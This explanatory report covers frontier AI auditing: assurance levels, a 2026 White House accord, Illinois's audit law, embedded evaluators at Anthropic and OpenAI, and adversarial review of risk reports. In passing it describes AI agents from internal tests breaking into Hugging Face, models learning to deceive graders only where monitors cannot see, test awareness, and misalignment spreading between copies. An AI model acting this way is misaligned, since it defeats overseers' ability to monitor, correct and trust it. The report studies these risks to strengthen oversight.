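An audit at AAL-1 covers one system and reveals little about the rest of the company. The paper warns of "portfolio blindness", where auditors examine the best-behaved product and miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. Even an accurate audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were running in internal tests.

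At AAL-2, auditors look at the company more broadly and base their conclusions mainly on evidence they collect themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, ask staff how decisions are really made, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This is enough to catch a company that is careless or selective, but not one that sets out to deceive them, because the company still controls much of what they see.

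Suppose a developer secretly trains a second version of its model to be loyal to the chief executive. Auditors at AAL-2 ask for samples of the training logs, and the developer leaves the secret run out of the records it samples from. The auditors find no sign of the run, even though everything they read is accurate.

AAL-3 closes this gap by accounting for the company's computing power. Chips that were busy for weeks with no recorded job would show up as a discrepancy, which the auditors would have the authority to investigate anywhere in the company. Several accredited auditors take part over several years, and their funding must come from outside the developer. An oversight body receives their full reports and can inspect the audit itself. The audit can work even if the company is dishonest, but it still requires at least one honest auditor.

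One honest auditor is useful only if they see the relevant evidence and their objection reaches somebody who can act on it. The proposal has a lead auditor coordinate the work and its conclusions. If the lead auditor is dishonest, a subcontractor who noticed the missing computing power would need a way to tell the oversight body directly.

The developer could also tamper with the records of computing use, and every auditor would then receive the same false figures. AAL-4 therefore calls for several teams, selected independently of one another, with "no shared dependencies". Suppose, for illustration, that each of three teams has a one in ten chance of missing the secret training run. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same log, and there is a one in twenty chance that somebody has removed the run from it, the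 chance that all three miss it is at least one in twenty. A single fault that defeats several checks at once is called a common-cause failure. To avoid it, teams at AAL-4 would need separate evidence as well as separate employers, which requires technical tools that are still immature.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, the paper judged that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year, given work on protecting companies' secrets and standardising methods. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible, but suggested that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment started soon. By the paper's own account, someone who suspects that a developer would exploit any chance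 to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. Only AAL-4 is designed for that degree of distrust.

### What the rules of 2026 require

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent committee of its board receive reports from the other three layers. This committee resembles the audit committees that American law requires of listed companies.

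The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. The order is also awkward, because each company is to hire its auditor at least a month before the standards are due, and the company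 writes those standards itself.

The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not say what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable result. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the complaint is fair. An AAL-1 audit would satisfy the accord, and so might something weaker. *Frontier AI Auditing* had called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company they audit, but six of the largest AI companies are due to hire their own auditors by then.

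Illinois will require audits under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Earlier laws on advanced AI in California and New York do not require them (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Under the Illinois law, a large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of its models. From January 1, 2028, it must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets requirements for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results (bill summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

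The audit duty applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company above the revenue threshold, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill.

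An annual audit with real access to documents and staff could reach AAL-2. For example, it could establish that a developer had skipped a test it promised in its framework. It is unlikely to reach AAL-3, which requires continuous monitoring over several years and funding from another source. Developers also write the frameworks they are audited against, so they can make compliance easier by writing vague commitments.

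The developer hires the auditor under both the accord and the Illinois law. Neither creates an equivalent of the PCAOB, but several groups want one for AI or have started doing parts of its work. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has published a standard, AEF-1, which requires that evaluators' pay not depend on the result and that they disclose any financial dependence on the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

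| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who disciplines the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US listed companies | Independent directors of the audited company | The audited company | The PCAOB |
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The pollution regulator, in theory |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, by lottery | A central pool | The regulator, with re-checks and pay for accuracy |
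| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody in particular |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No specialist body; the Attorney General enforces the act |
| Proposed "auditor of auditors" | Probably the developer, from accredited firms | The developer at lower levels; another source from AAL-3 | The new body |

A standards body would mainly change the last column. It could penalize lenient auditors, as the PCAOB does, but an auditor's income would still depend on the client. The body's own independence would matter a great deal, because if the six signatories wrote the standards and funded the body voluntarily, they could weaken every audit by weakening the standards. The PCAOB has some protection against this, because a compulsory levy funds most of its work and the government's securities regulator appoints its board. A body for AI would also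 have to agree on what a good audit involves before it could penalize auditors for falling short.

### The case for letting companies pay

Companies pay for their own audits almost everywhere, and there are good reasons for this. The company creates the risk, so it seems fair that it should pay to have it checked. It can also move quickly. The accord's signatories are due to have auditors three months after signing, whereas the first compulsory audits in Illinois will come about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. Staff may cooperate more with an auditor their company has chosen, and the company can ensure that anyone who sees its weights or security plans keeps them secret.

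Reputation can also discipline an auditor. If customers, insurers and investors want to know whether a model is safe, a report from a firm known for leniency is of little use to them, and therefore of little use to the developer. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They expect the effect to be stronger where a few large audit firms dominate, since each has more to lose. But they add that in the United States even very concentrated markets failed to keep reporting reliable without a regulator. Reputation also works only if people find out which reports were wrong. A bankruptcy eventually exposes false accounts, but a developer might use a badly audited model for years without an accident, and the auditor would look competent throughout.

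If a government assigned the auditors, it could send hostile ones to a company it disliked and friendly ones to a company it depended on, or use them to learn the companies' secrets. Letting a government choose would replace one party that everyone has to trust with another.

Much of the case for company-paid audits still holds if the company pays the auditor but does not choose it. The harm in Gujarat came from the plants' power to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a compulsory fee at a fixed rate does not give a company that power. Developers could pay into a common fund, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for the outside supervisors in their scheme. Each developer could reject auditors who failed a published security standard, and a lottery could choose among the rest. The auditor could serve one non-renewable term of several years and, like the judges in Madison's argument, be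 protected from dismissal for an unwelcome finding.

Nobody has tested this arrangement on an AI company, and the lottery would make little difference until there were more than two or three qualified auditors. Expense is a weak objection, because even the deepest audits would cost an estimated several million dollars a year, or around 1% of revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois audit rule covers.

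## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Even an auditor with secure pay and a long contract can report only on what the developer lets them see. Until recently, outsiders often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved partway through training) as well as the final candidates.

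### Why the finished model is not enough

Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier than the final checkpoint, and that tests of that checkpoint could not have caught them. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains this partly by the danger a model can pose long before its release. A misaligned model used inside the company might start running itself outside the company's controls, or tamper with the training of its successor.

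Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. Outsiders can't learn from testing a model whether the company's monitors cover all its agents or how its staff respond to an alert. At OpenAI, both the monitoring coverage and the staff response failed before the attack.

The history of a model's training can also help evaluators assess models that recognise tests. Suppose a model starts to deceive its graders halfway through training, and the developer penalises every deception that its monitors detect. By the end, the model may have stopped deceiving, or it may have learned to deceive only where the monitors cannot detect it. The finished model could get the same test results either way. Evaluators who have the earlier checkpoints and a record of the penalties have a better chance of telling which happened.

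Apollo has already used this kind of access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its earlier work with OpenAI showed that during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. Evaluators need to test more than one checkpoint to see such a trend.

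Embedded evaluators are meant to fill these gaps by working inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, as well as how its models behave.

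### The comparison with bank examiners

When Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, it took bank supervision as its precedent. US federal regulators assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, and some examiners have worked in a bank's offices for years. Federal law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank cannot negotiate the scope of an examination or make the examiners leave.

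An AI company can limit both what outside evaluators see and what they publish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the evaluator METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to step aside from auditing that client.

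The complaint about revocable access is correct. The complaint about closeness is harder to judge, because METR has published findings that Anthropic probably did not welcome, including one in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Regulators with legal powers can also become close to the companies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks, and he found a culture of deference to the banks.

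Evaluators can publish their findings, a freedom that bank examiners lack. American regulators keep examination reports secret, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. Secrecy is workable for them because they can order a bank to change its behaviour without telling anyone why. An embedded evaluator has no such power, so most of its influence comes from what it can publish.

### What the companies agreed to

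Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The stated aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices.

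According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive information. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access to models.

OpenAI's programme followed a month later. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". On November 16, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

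| Host and evaluator | People, time and payment | What the evaluator examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; METR takes no payment | Anthropic's models and safety practices, with employee-like access | No veto over conclusions; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
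| OpenAI and METR | METR takes no payment | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly its monitors later | Subject to OpenAI's general protocol, which covers publication and disclosure periods |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December; no payment | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
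| OpenAI and Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Goodfire will publish findings as work proceeds, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also read selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents behind safety cases. OpenAI pays for computing, devices and a temporary workspace.

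OpenAI also approves each member of the team, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests to see more. Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access, and it plans a broader assessment for early 2027.

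The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Suppose Transluce found that such a model lied to its testers while thousands of copies were doing OpenAI's research. The committee would receive the full finding, but the public would not. The public would therefore have to rely on the committee alone to oversee the models that outsiders know least about. Not For Private Gain warns that the non-profit may lack the staff and access to oversee the company properly, while noting that much of the relevant information is not public.

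According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first phase of its agreement with METR covers only one training run. Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitors.

If one transcript in a thousand shows misbehaviour, an evaluator who picks 3,000 at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if someone at the company has already removed those transcripts, reading 30,000 of the rest will not reveal the misbehaviour. METR's sample, like an audit at AAL-2, therefore protects better against carelessness than against concealment.

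Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to oversight. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that mainly helps OpenAI's researchers does not give the public an independent view of those models.

Anthropic also has a commercial partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate advanced AI. Anthropic's October statement says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too big to depend on any one client, but a joint investment this large gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

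### Reporting what the host refused

Outside evaluators who do not trust a developer can ask for the right to tell the public what it refused them. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo calls such provisions "meta-transparency" rights. METR had a version of this right for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

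The right to publish a refusal discourages developers from refusing, because readers can draw conclusions from it. How much they can conclude depends on how often innocent developers refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 developers in 100 have something damaging in their training logs, and that 9 of those 10 would refuse to show them. If 9 of the 90 innocent developers would also refuse, for ordinary reasons, then a refusal raises the probability that a developer has something damaging in its logs from 10% to 50%. But if routine confidentiality leads 54 of the 90 innocent developers to refuse, only 9 of the 63 refusals come from developers with something to hide, and the probability rises only to about 14%.

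Refusals are therefore most informative when they are rare. A common list of what every evaluator should see would help, because a company that withheld a listed item would stand out. No such list exists yet, and Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which should make its terms easier to compare with those of other evaluators.

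A more basic weakness of the right to report a refusal is that evaluators cannot ask for records they do not know about, such as those of a secret training run. They need somebody inside the company to tell them what is missing.

### When an employee's word needs the company's approval

OpenAI lets Apollo publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

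Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitors were switched off for a week during a training run. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI does, the public gets an official statement that the company would find hard to retract. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If Apollo doesn't have access to those records, it can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm the claim and that Apollo's conclusions are weaker as a result.

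There is a reasonable case for the rule. Employees misremember, speculate and repeat rumours, and a published report should not present a casual remark as a fact about the company. A formal attestation also makes someone accountable if the statement is false. Auditors similarly ask a client's managers to sign a letter confirming what they said during the audit.

But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they contradict the company's official account, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to withhold its attestation. The rule does little harm if evaluators can see the records, because they can use a tip to decide where to look. If their access is narrow, the rule gives the company a great deal of control over what staff can reveal. A better rule would let evaluators publish an employee's statement, labelled as unconfirmed and without the person's name, after giving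 the company time to reply.

OpenAI also limits Apollo's contact with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk freely to the evaluators. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to them and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

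OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. That is better than a ban, but an employee with concerns about a manager may not want the company to arrange the meeting.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo planned to assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion, that models did not attempt it in demanding tests, that they had not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to "selected" public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers.

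In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions were ongoing. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

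The two statements may not fully contradict each other. Chen referred to initial access, and OpenAI might have meant to widen it later, while Meinke was describing the full scope. The word "selected" in the original promise also left OpenAI free to choose very little. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could at best test the first of its four claims, and for only one model. Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

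Apollo had doubts about the pilot from the beginning. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

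Apollo's ability to complain in public is an advantage over the older arrangements, and the complaint came early enough for OpenAI to change course. Chen's reply also shows that complaining can be risky. OpenAI decides whether Apollo gets more access now and another contract later, so Apollo risks both by speaking up. Some evaluators in that position will keep quiet without anyone outside knowing.

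### Employees who go to the authorities

Employees who cannot speak freely to an evaluator may be able to go to the government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. They need only have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

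The protection has two important gaps. First, an engineer who maintains computer networks and notices agents getting onto the internet may not count as someone responsible for safety risks, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect a report of illegal conduct. Second, the act protects employees who take a warning to the Attorney General's office, which may lack the expertise to understand it, but not those who take it to outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo, which have that expertise.

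Company rules are similar. OpenAI tells employees they have the right to report to government agencies, and since 2024 it has run a line for anonymous reports. Its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. It also distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists using "non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct, though under record-keeping and not as a rule about safety warnings.

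An employee could reasonably find this hard to interpret. Many facts that matter to safety, such as how a company trained a model or how many agents it runs, are also trade secrets. Legislators could make the employee's choice easier by adding accredited evaluators to the people who may receive protected reports, provided the evaluators had to keep any trade secrets confidential. The employee would then not have to be on the company's approved list or guess whether the Attorney General would understand the problem.

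### Which limits security justifies

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Records of how people use a model can also contain customers' private data. Every additional person with access is another target for thieves. The evaluator METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models.

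These concerns justify much of what the companies have asked for. Evaluators can work on company devices in company offices, so that nothing sensitive leaves the building. Background checks and removing customers' names from transcripts are also reasonable. A developer can fairly redact the details of a security flaw or a training method. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it should have a fixed limit, or the company could postpone a damaging report until the model was out of date.

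Security is a weaker reason for the other limits. A company's Slack contains legal advice and personnel matters, but the company could keep those in closed channels and let evaluators read the channels where staff discuss training and monitoring. Protecting trade secrets might justify hiding the exact abilities of an unreleased model, but an evaluator could report that the model had deceived its testers, and this would give a rival nothing useful. Security also doesn't explain why an employee should need approval to talk to an evaluator whom the company has already screened and who works on the company's own machines.

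Anthropic promises six outsiders employee-like access, while Transluce says its terms at OpenAI fall short of that. The two companies have similar secrets and face similar risks of theft, which suggests that OpenAI could give outsiders more access without unusual danger. However, Anthropic's arrangement is less than two months old, and METR has yet to show how it works when the company badly wants to keep something from its evaluators.

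## Adversarial review: paying someone to find the flaw

Evaluators with access to a developer's offices can still go easy on the developer. Adversarial review tries to prevent this by giving one party the task of refuting a safety claim, along with enough access and an incentive to do so. A judge who did not make the claim then considers the dispute. The Catholic Church long used a similar arrangement, in which a church lawyer, popularly known as the devil's advocate, argued against each candidate for sainthood.

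Unlike an auditor, who tries to reach a balanced opinion, the critic in an adversarial review argues only one side, and the developer provides balance by arguing the other. This is attractive to anyone who trusts neither party, because both can exaggerate as long as each exposes the other's exaggerations. It still requires an honest judge who can tell a serious flaw from a clever quibble, and the critic and developer must not have privately agreed on the outcome.

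A complete review has six steps, and a dishonest or careless party can spoil any of them.

| Step | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The developer states what it believes and how confident it is | The claim is too vague to refute |
| Evidence | The developer hands over what supports the claim and what might undermine it | The developer leaves out the damaging part |
| Attack | The critic looks for false premises, weak inferences and dangers the case omits | The critic lacks the skill, the time or a reason to try |
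| Reply | The developer answers each objection or changes the claim | The developer answers the weak objections and ignores the strong one |
| Ruling | The judge decides which objections stand and what should follow | The judge cannot follow the argument, or answers to the developer |
| Record | Someone publishes the objections, the replies and the ruling | The developer edits the record |

### Getting the critic to try

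When a critic finds no flaw, the argument may be sound, or the critic may not have looked very hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 safety cases have a serious flaw. A critic who finds 80% of these flaws will pass 76 cases, 6 of them flawed, so a case that passes has about an 8% chance of being flawed. A critic who finds only 20% will pass 94 cases, 24 of them flawed, so passing that review lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to only about 26%.

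The judge therefore needs to test how good the critic is, even if the critic has a good reputation. One way is to plant flaws and count how many the critic reports, much as Lamerton and Roger hid a loyalty in small models to see which tests would detect it.

How the critic is paid also matters. A flat fee gives the critic no reason to keep looking after the first week, while a fee for every objection invites trivial ones. A bounty, which pays only for findings that a judge accepts, avoids both problems but creates a lot of work for the judge. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) ran a five-week public bounty in 2025 for reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. They received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine, so the judges had about 33 entries to assess for each award. An unclaimed bounty is also little evidence that a system is sound if potential claimants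 had no access to the system.

### How a critic attacks a safety case

A critic only has to show that the argument for a model's safety fails, not that the model is dangerous. Most of the public examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which are a kind of safety case. The series began with a trial run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by two of its own staff and the other METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which agreed with the conclusion.

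Later reviews were more critical of Anthropic. In its February 2026 report, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research and development. Its argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, a criticism that would have been fair even if the risk was in fact very low. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that took the changes into account, with an appendix on how the two differed. Publishing both let readers see what METR had said before Anthropic responded.

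A reviewer can also accept the inference and challenge the evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, its main objection was that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make the test results weaker evidence.

A critic can also look for a danger that the case leaves out. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticizes developers for ignoring the possibility that misalignment could spread among copies of a model after the company has started using it. Redwood Research found no discussion of this in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, xAI's on Grok 4.1 or Meta's on Muse Spark. Anthropic's earlier report on its Mythos model did discuss it, and Redwood Research largely agreed with the analysis, but the report's overall risk assessment never referred back to it. Anyone can make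 this kind of criticism using only the published document.

A critic who has only the document cannot find some flaws. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security aspects of the report of that name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Even the most careful reading of the company's previous safety arguments would not have revealed this gap, because the fault was in how the company ran its filters.

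### METR's review of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was "low", where its previous report had said "very low". Anthropic divided the argument into eight claims, which makes it unusually easy to attack. In ordinary language, they are roughly as follows:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they are hiding.
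- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in certain situations.
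- Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that affects a model everywhere.
- Anthropic has considered the right dangers.
- The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

A critic could use the report's wording to find weak points in its argument. Anthropic had only modest confidence that its safeguards would stop a thoroughly misaligned model, so its case depends heavily on such a model being very unlikely to exist. The report gives four lines of evidence for this: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, a review of how the company trained the models being assessed, and its alignment tests. According to the report, two of the four make severe misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". They can add up to "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that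 recognised tests could mislead Anthropic in the alignment tests, and earlier models could have misled it in the same way. Anthropic lists such test awareness among the limitations of its assessment.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the argument held together, and they saw examples missing from the public version, but they had no way to discover anything that Anthropic had left out of both versions.

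Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They reached this view mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The unpublished examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

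Agreement of this kind won't last as models improve. Limited ability is also hard to demonstrate. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report, and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the general trend in model abilities and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The judgment is reasonable, but it is weak support for the part of the safety case that METR found most convincing.

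Critics can also use what a developer admits. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a case in which agents at Anthropic had access to sensitive resources but ran without monitoring or restrictions. Such lapses make it less convincing to claim that safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

METR's review falls short of full adversarial review because METR had to act as both critic and judge, and Anthropic still decided what to do with the findings. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. Readers still have to trust that METR would have written the same review without the veto.

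A deeper review can be harder for readers to check. METR had much more access for its November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside judge who cannot see it has little way to tell whether METR chose the right one.

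### Rivals as critics

A competitor has the expertise to find flaws in a developer's models and a commercial reason to look. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment and safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August, under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

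Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models overall. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered or agreed with users when it should not have. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking their rules. On questions designed to test whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

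Anthropic's praise for o3 is believable because o3 is a competitor's model. The criticisms are harder to interpret, since each company designed its own tests and had probably already trained its own models with similar tests in mind. The arrangement was also reciprocal, so a company that published a harsh report could expect one in return. The exercise covered models that were already public. Neither company reviewed the other's safety case for internal deployment, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

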